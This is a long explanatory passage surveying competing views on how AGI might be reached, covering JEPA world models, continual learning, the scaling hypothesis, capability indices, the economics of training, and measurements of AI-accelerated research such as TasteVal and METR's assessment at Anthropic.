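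LeCun's usual examples are driving and housework. A teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice, and a ten-year-old can clear a dinner table the first time someone asks, but a system that writes good legal prose can't get a robot to do either. He concludes that text leaves out most of what people know about the world. AMI Labs likewise says that real intelligence starts "in the world," not in language.

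A language model can give a probability to every possible next word because its vocabulary is finite, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. Most of the differences between those frames are trivial, such as the exact movement of each leaf on a tree. In its launch statement, reproduced in Conffab's *Real World. Real Intelligence* (2026), the company argues that generative models do badly on such data because so much of it is unpredictable. LeCun's alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts only a summary of the next frame.

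Suppose a robot arm has to move a cup. A network called the encoder, E, turns the camera image o into a list of numbers, the embedding. A second network, the predictor P, takes the embedding and the arm's next action a, and predicts the embedding of the image that will follow. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) gives the quantity that training reduces, which is roughly:

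loss = ‖P(E(oₜ), aₜ) − E(oₜ₊₁)‖² + λR

The first term is the squared distance between the predicted embedding and the actual one. Because the model doesn't have to reconstruct the image, the encoder can leave out details the predictor can't predict, such as a flicker of light on the cup.

With this term alone, the encoder could turn every image into the same numbers, which would make every prediction perfect but useless. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026), a paper on self-driving cars, explains this problem, which researchers call representation collapse. The second term, R, prevents it by penalizing embeddings that are not spread out, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

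The trained pair of networks is a world model, though not a symbolic one like those Astra wrote. To use it, an engineer supplies a picture of the goal, such as the cup on the shelf, which the encoder turns into an embedding. A search program then tries sequences of actions in the model and picks the one whose predicted final embedding is closest to the goal's. The robot carries out the first few actions, takes a new picture and plans again. This method needs no reward and no training on that task.

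JEPA can require little computing power. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, describes a JEPA with 15 million parameters that was trained on a single graphics chip in a few hours. It planned up to 48 times faster than world models built on large pre-trained networks, and did about as well on a range of simulated control tasks.

Long tasks are harder because small prediction errors add up and the number of possible action sequences grows very quickly. The first step may also bring a robot no closer to the goal picture, as when it has to lift a cup before moving it sideways. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) addresses these problems by having one predictor plan in large steps and another fill in the small ones. In tests with objects and surroundings that were new to it, a real robot arm succeeded in 70 percent of attempts to pick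 up and place a cup and 60 percent with a box. The same low-level model without the hierarchy failed every attempt. The tests used only ten pairs of starting and goal positions, so the exact percentages mean little, but the difference is large.

Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026), in *H-JEPA*, went further and gave each level its own embeddings. LeCun is again an author, and several of his co-authors work at AMI Labs. In one test, a simulated four-legged robot had to cross a maze. The model's top level plans a rough route, and the first predicted stop becomes the goal for the level below. Each level sets a goal for the next in this way, and the lowest level moves the legs. With three levels, success rose from 18 to 73 percent, and planning took less computing power.

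The higher levels also dropped the position of the robot's legs and kept its position in the maze, though nobody had programmed them to. The legs move too quickly to predict far ahead. LeCun's theory predicts this result, which is a form of abstraction learned by gradient descent. This abstraction was less clear in tasks where a robot handles objects, because nothing there changes much faster than anything else. A three-level model did poorly at pushing a block, probably because the training recordings were short. Zhang and colleagues also applied the method to videos of real robots, but they only compared its plans with the recordings and did not use it to control a robot.

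These results mostly don't show a way of learning that needs less data. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes the summary of V-JEPA 2, an earlier model from LeCun's group at Meta, which learned from over a million hours of internet video, more than a century of continuous watching. It then needed only a small amount of robot data, so JEPA may reduce the data needed for adaptation while still requiring as much training data as a language model.

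JEPA also seems to benefit from scale in the familiar way. At Meta, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, trained predictors with between 22 million and 8 billion parameters on recordings of 12 kinds of robot. The error followed a scaling law, a formula that predicts it from the computing power C used in training:

error = A · C^(α − γ ln C) + E

A, α and γ are fitted constants, and E here is the error that would remain however much computing power one used. Larger models also did better on a real robot. Those with at least 2 billion parameters kept the gripper closed after picking something up, while smaller ones often opened it and dropped the object. Someone who thinks scale and engineering are enough could cite this paper as easily as LeCun could.

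The narrower claim that predicting embeddings works better than reconstructing images has better support. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, describes a comparison in which models trained to predict learned embeddings with more information relevant to action than models trained to reconstruct. The survey also covers work on an unsolved problem. A basic JEPA makes a single prediction even when several outcomes are possible, such as a car turning left or right at a junction. With a squared-error loss, the best single prediction is the average of the two outcomes, which may not match any real future. A version of JEPA that predicts probabilities is so far supported only by theory and toy experiments.

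LeCun's critics can accept the case for JEPA in robotics and still doubt that general AI requires it. Language models learn a good deal about the world from text and images, and Astra wrote its own models of unfamiliar games in Python. LeCun could answer that the rules of a game are much easier to write as a program than the workings of a kitchen. A fair test would be whether a household robot can learn a new chore in an unfamiliar kitchen from a handful of demonstrations. If a JEPA succeeds and a generative model with the same training data and computing power does not, that would be strong evidence for LeCun's view. If generative models succeed first, JEPA would look like one useful design among several.

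### Networks that never stop learning

The JEPA models above learn from collected recordings and then stop, as language models do. Richard Sutton thinks stopping is the mistake. He is a founder of reinforcement learning and wrote "The Bitter Lesson", an influential essay in favor of general methods that exploit computing power. He and his former student Khurram Javed have started a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continually from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he objects even to the phrase "continual learning" because, to him, "all learning is continual".

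Sutton and Javed base this on the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. An agent therefore can't store the right response to every situation and has to rely on approximations. The best approximations depend on where the agent is and what it is doing, so it has to keep revising them. A taxi driver who moves from Lima to Oslo, for example, needs to learn Oslo's streets but can forget some of Lima's. On this view, a frozen network would fall behind even if its training data had been perfect.

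They also call synthetic data, generated by models or simulators, "a big mistake", presumably because a simulator is always simpler than the world. Sutton estimates that large language models are roughly a quarter of intelligence. Sutskever has a higher opinion of pre-training, which he says captures the world as people have projected it onto text, but he agrees about continual learning. The superintelligence he imagines would start out like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little, and would learn each job by doing it.

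Simply continuing to train a network by gradient descent doesn't work well, for two reasons. One is catastrophic forgetting. A network uses the same parameters for many tasks, so the updates that teach it Norwegian may make it worse at Spanish. The other is loss of plasticity, in which a network trained on one task after another gradually becomes unable to learn new ones.

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, including Sutton, demonstrated the second problem in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024). They trained a network on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of image apart, such as crocodiles and guitars. On early tasks it got about 89 percent right. By the 2,000th task, which was no harder on average, it got about 77 percent, roughly the same as a network with no hidden layers. In another experiment, a network learned 5 kinds of image, then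 10, and so on up to 100. Its final accuracy was about five percentage points below that of a network trained on all 100 from scratch. A simulated four-legged robot also got worse at walking when the researchers kept changing how slippery the ground was.

Part of the explanation is that connections carrying no signal stop learning, as in Marcus's experiment with even numbers. During long training, some units get stuck at zero for every input, and others become duplicates of each other. Random starting weights give the network a wide variety of units to build on, but ordinary training randomizes the weights only once, at the start.

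Continual backpropagation keeps supplying it. The algorithm trains the network in the usual way and also keeps a running score for each unit:

usefulness = average of (size of the unit's output × total size of its outgoing weights)

The algorithm regularly resets a few of the least useful units. Each gets new random incoming weights, and its outgoing weights start at zero so that the reset unit doesn't disturb the network's answers. New units are protected from another reset until they have had time to become useful. In a layer of 500 units, a replacement rate of one in 10,000 per step would replace about one unit every 20 steps. That was enough to keep the network learning well through thousands of image tasks. Some simpler methods that keep the weights small also helped, but less consistently.

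Sutton now says that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind this algorithm, but the 2024 experiments don't establish that. The test on a series of image pairs measured how well the network learned each new task, not how well it remembered old ones, and in the experiment with 100 kinds of image, the earlier kinds stayed in the training data. The algorithm resets only the least useful units, but gradient descent keeps changing the useful ones too. Curing forgetting would therefore take more than selective resetting, and the network would have to be tested on what it learned long ago.

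Brockman's remark about written notes is the obvious reply to Oak Lab. The big world hypothesis implies that an agent has to keep updating something, but not necessarily its parameters. People are also small compared with the world, and they rely partly on maps and diaries. Developers can also train a new model every few months. It is still unclear whether notes and retraining can replace practice on the job. A good test would give a continual learner and a frozen model with good notes the same job for months. If the continual learner did better and kept its older skills, Sutton and Javed would have a strong case. If the two did equally well, continual learning would be a way to save resources but not a requirement. The savings could be large, since Oak Lab is aiming for a mind with a trillion parameters that runs on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses.

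### An algorithm still to be found in the brain

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks the gap between brains and current AI is wider than any one of these proposals suggests. He expects AGI to use a form of model-based reinforcement learning that nobody has discovered. In model-based methods, an agent learns a model of how its environment works and uses it to plan or to practice in simulation. The reinforcement learning that developers usually apply to language models is model-free, meaning it uses no such model.

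In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Byrnes lists several ways in which brains differ from large language models. Brains learn continually, and the fine circuits of the cortex look nothing like the layers of a language model. Brains also lack what he calls true imitative learning. Pre-training directly adjusts a network to reproduce what people wrote, and he says nothing in the brain works that way.

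The essay under discussion objects that comparisons of human and machine learning are usually unfair. A teenager who learns to drive in 30 hours has had nearly two decades of other experience, while a self-driving system may start from nothing. Byrnes accepts this and imagines a learning algorithm that spends the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching YouTube and reading books, and then gets 30 hours in a real car. He says that no known general algorithm would then drive like a person, and that if one existed, companies such as Waymo and Tesla would have used it because it would have been far easier than what they did.

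The essay's author proposed a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, a system that learns a model of its environment and plans with it. The author gives it about a 60 percent chance of learning to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving experience. That is over 17,000 hours, and the challenge allows only 30 hours. The author also concedes that a few ideas are still missing, and expects them to resemble current methods and to need more computing power. The two sides still disagree about how much the missing ideas will differ from current methods.

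Byrnes doesn't think imagined practice closes the gap either. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and other board games, played some 40 million games against itself. If it had needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and had imagined the rest, Byrnes would still count all 40 million as part of its learning, and he doesn't believe people mentally rehearse on anything like that scale.

Byrnes also points out that people born blind are just as intelligent as everyone else, as are people who are both deaf and blind, even though he roughly estimates that well over 90 percent of the data reaching the brain is visual. Human intelligence therefore can't depend on a large supply of images. LeCun, who emphasizes video, could reply that blind people still act in the physical world and learn its regularities by touch. That reply defends learning from the world, but it makes the quantity of video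 less important.

A rival explanation is that the brain is like a language model with 100 trillion parameters, and that its size accounts for both its efficiency and its lead over today's AI. Byrnes admits that this explanation "hangs together" but thinks it is wrong. He has guessed that a single consumer gaming chip could train and run an AGI that thinks at human speed, which sharply conflicts with the rival explanation. His view would gain strong support if a small system learned a new trade from a normal amount of experience. His central claim would fail if a much larger language model became a fast, adaptable learner with only minor changes to its training.

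Until one of those things happens, his view is little help in predicting when AGI will arrive, because researchers might find the algorithm next month or not for decades. This is true to some degree of any view that an idea is missing. Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts from much the same premise as Byrnes and concludes that AGI isn't close. Byrnes draws the more worrying conclusion that if the missing piece is an algorithm that runs on cheap hardware, there may be little warning before someone finds it.

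## The view that scale and engineering remove the limits

Many AI developers doubt that AGI requires another fundamental breakthrough. The title of Sequoia Capital's interview with OpenAI's former head of research, Bob McGrew, sums up this view: *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*. They think today's weaknesses come from networks that are too small, are trained on too little variety of data, or are given too little time to reason, so more computing power and steady engineering should remove those weaknesses. They often cite "The Bitter Lesson" and the scaling hypothesis as if they were the same idea, but someone can accept one and reject the other.

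### Seventy years of losing to brute force

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) describes a pattern he sees throughout the history of AI. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps at first, but progress then stalls and a more general method that uses far more computing power overtakes their approach. He attributes this to the falling cost of computation. Adding human knowledge is a good strategy with today's computers, but within a few years much more computing power becomes available, and methods that can use it perform better.

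The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to build programs around how people understand the game. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Sutton concludes that developers should build in only search and learning, the two methods that seem to keep improving as computing power grows.

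Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" is advice about research strategy. He doesn't claim in it that general methods will reach any particular goal or that today's networks are the right general method, and his work on continual learning shows that he thinks they aren't. He wanted agents that can "discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered", and a critic could cite that line as an objection to models that learn from human writing.

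The economist Brad DeLong asks where Sutton's lesson stops applying (DeLong 2025, *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*). Sutton's examples all have a clear measure of success, such as a won game or a correctly transcribed word, but running a school does not. The winning programs also kept some built-in structure. Sutton mentions that modern vision systems still use convolution, the weight sharing that Marcus accepted as a partial fix for his objection.

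### The scaling hypothesis

In May 2020, just after OpenAI announced GPT-3, the pseudonymous writer Gwern set out a prediction about neural networks in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2, but much the same design.

The strong form of the hypothesis is that once researchers have a design that works at any size, they only need to train ever larger networks on varied data. Sophisticated behavior would then appear because it is the easiest way to do well on all that data. Gwern compares this to the human brain, which looks much like a scaled-up primate brain. In the weak form, very large networks are still necessary, but researchers will also have to invent several algorithms and fit them together. Gwern thought OpenAI was betting on the strong form and DeepMind on the weak one.

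If AGI turned out to need a new learning algorithm, the strong hypothesis would be false, but the bitter lesson could still hold, provided the algorithm was general and made good use of more computing power.

### How more of the same could produce something new

Gwern's explanation starts with the error in predicting text, measured in bits per character. One bit is the error in guessing a coin flip. A program that guesses characters at random has an error of 8 bits per character. Learning how common each letter is lowers this to about 5, and learning to spell lowers it to 3 or 4. The program's sentences start to make sense at around 2 bits, compared with about 0.7 for people.

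The later gains in prediction look tiny but require much more ability. If a 70-character sentence begins with "Janelle" and later needs a pronoun, a model that picks "he" or "she" at random loses one bit, or less than 0.02 bits per character. Predicting that ice cream in a freezer will freeze rather than melt reduces the error by a similarly small amount. Gwern infers that closing the last part of the gap between models and people would take most of what we call intelligence.

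Gwern had long found this argument unconvincing because it shows what very good prediction would require, but not that training will achieve it. A model might need more text than exists, or it might keep memorizing facts without ever learning to reason.

Larger and more varied training sets can make memorizing a bad strategy. There are a million ways to add two numbers between 0 and 999, and a table of the answers takes far more room than a rule for carrying digits. A network trained on a few hundred sums can memorize them, but once it is trained on sums of every kind, it does better to learn the rule. Gwern cites a similar change in game-playing programs. Those that practiced on hundreds of levels learned those levels and got worse at others, while those that practiced on thousands began to cope with new ones. Similarly, enough photographs of cows on beaches and in barns would make grass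 a poor clue for recognizing cows. This helps with the kinds of variation in the data, but gives less reason to expect success with kinds that are missing.

Larger models also reach a given error with less data, although Patel estimates that even an infinitely large model would still need about a tenth as much. One of Patel's readers replied that abilities may not improve in proportion to the drop in error. A small drop could take a model past some threshold, after which it would need far fewer examples to learn a new task.

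GPT-3 is the best evidence for this possibility. It could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict text. The internet contains many lists, translations and quizzes in which the first few lines reveal the pattern, so a model that works out patterns quickly makes better predictions. On this account, pre-training supplies the general knowledge and the prompt only has to add what is new, so adapting the model takes little data and computation even though training it takes a lot of both.

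More time to reason also lets a model catch its own mistakes. A model that gets each step of a 100-step proof right 99 percent of the time will complete the whole proof correctly only about 37 percent of the time. If it also notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, its success rate rises to about 90 percent. The benefit depends on how well the model can recognize mistakes, which are easier to spot in algebra than in business strategy.

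### The record of failed predictions

Supporters of scaling also point out that skeptics have often been wrong. Chollet's forecast about writing code and Marcus's suspicion that deep learning was nearing its limits both now look wrong. Even Gwern expected the benefits of size to fade by about 100 billion parameters, but GPT-3 showed no sign of this.

The forum post *larger language models may disappoint you* predicted that models bigger than GPT-3 would not be "smart" in any new way. It said they would get better at producing text that sounds like abstract reasoning, but that this would achieve little. Claude has since helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Progress can also be very fast once it starts. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored below 10 percent on the hardest part of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, in early 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5*. Fable 5,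 released in June, scored 88 percent.

This record of failed predictions is a good reason to doubt claims that deep learning can't do a particular task because it takes real understanding. It is weaker evidence that every limit will disappear. Many of the failed predictions were about tasks whose results a computer can check, such as writing code. Learning from little data and resisting attackers are different kinds of achievement, and most of the successes so far involve neither.

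Scale was only part of the cause. The forum post was about larger language models, whereas the Claude that worked on the Riemann hypothesis had also been trained with reinforcement learning. The table gives a rough judgment of what overcame several obstacles.

| Obstacle | What overcame it | Contribution of scale |
|---|---|---|
| Learning a task from a few examples in the prompt | A much larger version of GPT-2 | Almost everything |
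| Hard mathematics and programming | Reinforcement learning on checkable problems, with longer reasoning | Large, but only after the method changed |
| Mastering unfamiliar games | Better models that also write notes and programs | Unclear, because the setup mattered too |
| Learning a job over many months | Nothing yet, though notes help | Unknown |
| Adversarial examples | Nothing yet | Not enough to remove them |

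### Measuring the pace

Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, tries to measure overall progress with a single number. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines dozens of benchmarks, which differ in difficulty and which not every model has taken. Epoch described the basic method when it built a similar index for mathematics:

chance of a right answer = σ(a × (θ − b))

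Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ turns any number into a probability, and gives 50 percent when ability equals difficulty. Fitting all the results together lets Epoch compare models that have no test in common. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150, so only the differences between scores are meaningful.

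The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering. At that pace, the record would have reached about 168 by November 2026, but Epoch's November 11 newsletter reported a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 169 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the new record within days.

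A model with a high overall score can still be stronger in some fields than in others. Lee first reported Astra's scores as 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Epoch refits the whole index as it adds models, so old scores shift by a few points. High scores also don't guarantee good work. Epoch tried Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on tasks from its own offices, and Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

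AI is also getting better at practical work, though from a much lower starting point. The Remote Labor Index measures whether AI can complete whole freelance projects, such as architectural drawings or animations. *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026) reports that the best success rate rose from 2.5 percent in October 2025 to 16.1 percent in July 2026. After trying Fable 5.2, the business professor Ethan Mollick called it "almost" AGI in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026). He still found important gaps, but they were harder to describe because they were no longer simple errors or made-up facts.

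### When does a new method count as engineering?

The index also helps to separate the effect of scale from that of changes in method. Models without the new kind of reasoning improved by 6 points a year, less than half the pace of reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight possible growth curves on four measures of progress. On three of them, the best predictions came from fitting a separate straight line to each kind of model. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

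Epoch can't say exactly what caused the acceleration. Developers began using more reinforcement learning at about the same time as they gave models more computing power to answer each question. The three measures that sped up all focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. The fourth, a set of unusual programming problems, showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, which may differ from the conditions in which models train. It also had little data from before 2024.

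This history gives only limited support to the strong scaling hypothesis. Pre-training was still helping, but the faster progress came with a change of method. The history supports the bitter lesson more strongly, because reinforcement learning and long reasoning are ways of using more computing power for learning and search.

Gwern complained that skeptics first doubted scaling and then, once it worked, dismissed it as obvious. Supporters can make the opposite mistake by calling every later discovery "engineering", which makes their view impossible to disprove because whatever eventually works counts as support for it.

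They can avoid this by saying in advance which changes are allowed. A strict version of the view would permit only larger models, more data and more computing power. A looser one would permit any method that trains a large network by gradient descent and keeps improving with more computing power. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems fits the looser version easily, because researchers had known its main ingredients for decades. The looser version would look wrong if several more years of rapidly growing investment left models no better at tasks such as learning a job over many months.

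But LeCun's JEPA and Sutton's continual backpropagation would also fit the looser version, so someone who accepts that version may disagree with LeCun and Sutton only about how hard the remaining ideas will be to find.

### What frontier researchers expect

In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) interviewed three researchers about AI that speeds up its own development. Patel asked them what the most likely technical reason would be if superintelligent AIs have not transformed the world by 2036. Patel was asking for the best case against rapid progress, so their answers are not forecasts.

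Beren Millidge, the chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, imagined models that excel at everything developers put into a benchmark or a training exercise but do poorly in the real world, much like Sutskever's example of the student who practiced too much. Millidge thought this would happen only if models failed to generalize and continual learning also remained unsolved, and considered it unlikely because reinforcement learning already produces some generalization.

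John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, gave more weight to bottlenecks. A model can write far more code than a person without making a researcher 100 times more productive, because the work still depends on things the model does badly, such as judgment and checking itself. He also described a cycle in which people greet each new model as AGI and then find it "starts to feel dumb after a month or so". Optimists have therefore made failed predictions too, and the cycle could repeat more times than people expect.

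Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten, thinks the answer depends on how far current methods are from the best learner that could run on a chip. If they are already close, even the millions of automated researchers that people expect to overcome every other bottleneck would find little to improve.

The three questioned how well training carries over to real work and how quickly AI can improve itself. None argued that neural networks are incapable of general intelligence, and a slow route to superintelligence might still pass through AGI.

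A reader called Nathan defended scaling more boldly in a reply to Patel's essay on data efficiency. He compared the field's concern with continual learning and sample efficiency to the bad career strategy of working on your weaknesses instead of your strengths. He argued that the brain shows efficient learning is possible, but that copying it might take $100 trillion of research, while existing methods will clearly produce transformative models. Patel agreed that companies should keep scaling, but thought that comparing models with people still shows what companies have to solve before AGI. Another reader pointed out that Nathan's argument works best if the goal is a technology that complements people, and that the weaknesses still matter if the goal is to replace people at all work.

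Gwern has also come to think that ordinary scaling misses something. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024, updated to June 2026), Gwern says deep learning looks like the final paradigm of AI, but lists poor data efficiency and persistent adversarial examples among the facts that still need explaining. Gwern suggests training far larger networks on small, diverse and carefully filtered datasets, in much bigger steps than usual. Such a network would perform badly for most of its training and memorize little, but might eventually generalize as people do. Gwern considers the idea unlikely to be right, and proposes testing it by training models with trillions of parameters for relatively few steps, then giving them arithmetic problems and small images designed to fool them.

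## The view that general AI can come first

Dwarkesh Patel's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, published in June 2026, gives a more careful defense of Nathan's advice to build on the strengths of existing methods. Patel argued that a developer who can't make a model learn from little data can pay for a great deal of data instead, and that the expense may hardly matter if enough people use the result. He thought the data problem was real and doubted that larger models would solve it, but he saw no need to solve it before AI could take over common office tasks.

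### Spreading the cost of training

To teach a model to write securities filings, a developer pays experts to write sample filings, explain their reasoning and create grading rubrics. Patel estimates that teaching each such skill takes at least hundreds of experts. The model then attempts each exercise hundreds or thousands of times during reinforcement learning. Patel regards this as manufacturing data, because the developer uses computing power to find correct answers and then trains the model on them.

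The method works only if the model succeeds now and then. If each attempt has a probability p of success, the average wait is:

attempts until the first success = 1/p

A model that succeeds once in 500 attempts can learn from its successes, but one that succeeds once in a billion will almost never have any, so the developer first needs the experts' examples to raise its success rate.

Nobody would train a person this way. As Patel remarks, someone who had to read all the public code on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer would never repay the effort, because one person can work on only one project at a time. A developer can run many copies of a trained model at once and spread the cost over billions of sessions:

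cost per job = T/N + r

T is the cost of training, N is the number of jobs the trained worker or model then does, and r is the cost of each job. Suppose, for illustration, that training a person for some task costs $10,000 and training a model costs $100 million. Each job then costs $30 in wages for the person or $1 in computing power for the model.

| How often the task comes up | Cost per job for a person | Cost per job for the model |
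|---|---|---|
| Common: each person does 5,000 jobs, the model 100 million | $2 + $30 = $32 | $1 + $1 = $2 |
| Rare: there are only 1,000 jobs in the whole world | $10 + $30 = $40 | $100,000 + $1 = $100,001 |

For the common task, training the model costs 10,000 times as much as training a person, but the model still does each job for a sixteenth of the price. A person costs $32 a job, and the model becomes cheaper after about 3.2 million jobs.

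The developer may not get paid for all of those jobs. Patel cites Epoch's estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by only four months. He thinks rivals catch up so fast because they can train their models on a leading model's answers. Customers still get the cheap work, but a developer with a four-month lead has less reason to pay for training on skills that few people need.

### Rare tasks and new problems

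The second row of the table shows where the argument fails, though the row may exaggerate the problem because skills overlap. If practice on securities filings also helps with loan agreements, then N should include both, and a rare task may need little training of its own. Sutskever and his critics disagree about how far practice on one task carries over to another.

The argument is harder to apply to jobs that bring a new problem every day. Each problem comes up once, and nobody has time to train a model on it first. The model has to rely on what it already knows and what it can learn from the prompt, so adaptation efficiency matters here even if training sample efficiency doesn't. Patel counts software engineering among these jobs. In June he was willing to bet that demand for human software engineers would rise by 2028, largely because AI would make them more useful.

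Many jobs mix common tasks with new problems. If an accountant spends 90 percent of the week on common tasks, AI might do most of the work without replacing the accountant. Such a system might meet the OpenAI charter's standard of "most economically valuable work" if we count hours, but not if we count whole jobs.

Patel used to give more weight to AI's inability to learn on the job. In 2025, according to *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, he called the lack of continual learning a "huge bottleneck". He compared instructing a model through its prompt to teaching the saxophone to a series of students, each of whom gets one try before the next takes over with notes on what went wrong. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn the details of a job as well as a person does.

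The researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that people mostly learn on the job by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which reinforcement learning can also do. He thinks AI is worse at this only in degree, because it judges its own work less reliably and learns less from each correction. If so, steady improvement could be enough, but a firm would still have to pay for much more correction than a new employee needs.

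### Handing the problem to automated researchers

Patel says the AI companies have a second plan for the jobs that developers can't prepare a model for, which is to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers solve the sample efficiency problem. This requires AI research to consist largely of tasks that developers *can* prepare a model for. There is some reason to think it does, since a small experiment can often show within hours whether a new training method lowers a model's loss.

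If amortization is enough, AI will do most human work while its limits remain. Under the companies' plan, a narrower AI would instead remove those limits before fully general AI arrives. Sutskever and Byrnes could therefore be right that an important idea is missing, and AGI could still arrive within a few years, because an AI might find that idea.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests part of what such a machine would have to do. It defines research taste as the ability to choose interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, and it tests the last two. Its eight tasks include choosing data for pre-training and making a model resist adversarial prompts. The model under test describes an experiment in words, and a second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes all the code, runs the experiment on a single graphics chip and reports the results. The first model then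 decides what to try next. A run ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours of elapsed time.

Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked under the same limits with the same coding model. At least two experts tried each task, and the best attempt became the standard for the comparison:

compute multiplier = expert's chip time to reach a score ÷ model's chip time to reach the same score

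If an expert took 40 hours to reach their final score and the model passed it after 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, so it would typically need about 17 hours to match what an expert did in 40. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's, including salary. The multiplier of the best models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

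Final scores improved more slowly. Measured against the experts, they doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no sign of acceleration. Both trends can be right because progress on a task usually slows as the easy gains run out, so a model that finishes only slightly ahead of an expert may have passed the expert's best score long before it finished.

To look for new ideas, Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model sort 540 final submissions by whether each tuned a known recipe, combined known parts, changed one of the parts or invented a new one. None contained an invention, and neither did about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs. The human experts invented nothing either. Of their submissions, 20 percent tuned a recipe, 72 percent combined known parts and 8 percent changed one. Forty hours on one chip may be too little time for inventing something to be worthwhile.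 The result therefore doesn't show that models are less inventive than people, but it also gives no reason to expect models to discover the kind of principle Sutskever has in mind.

Real research also lacks the clear scores that made these tasks easy to judge. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though four tasks are too few to be sure of the size of the drop. Models were less careful with evidence, too. The best human researchers first measured how much their results varied by chance and then ignored any smaller improvement, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its results.

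Models seem to be worse at choosing which problem to work on, the part of taste that TasteVal leaves out. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models choose between pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and an estimated 77 percent agreement among people. The test has only 92 pairs, and the proposal researchers prefer may not be the one that would succeed.

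### The pace of research at Anthropic

TasteVal's experiments each fit on one chip, but METR tried to measure how much AI speeds up research at a whole company. Over 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, its staff studied internal data on models, computing power and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), though Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free for the work.

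METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, where scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as in the earlier period (95 percent confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8).

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable ways of analyzing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. To explain the lower figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

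METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current speed-up to AI, but thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders cannot check much of this assessment. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR also saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too.

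Neither METR nor Jaffe and Sherburn measured whether new models learn from less data. A company could double its pace by producing training exercises twice as fast, while its models still needed as much data as before. That would still help the amortization argument. If automation cut the cost of training in the earlier example from $100 million to $100,000, the model would become cheaper than a person after about 3,200 jobs instead of 3.2 million. Many more tasks would then be worth training for, though this would not help with a problem that comes up only once.

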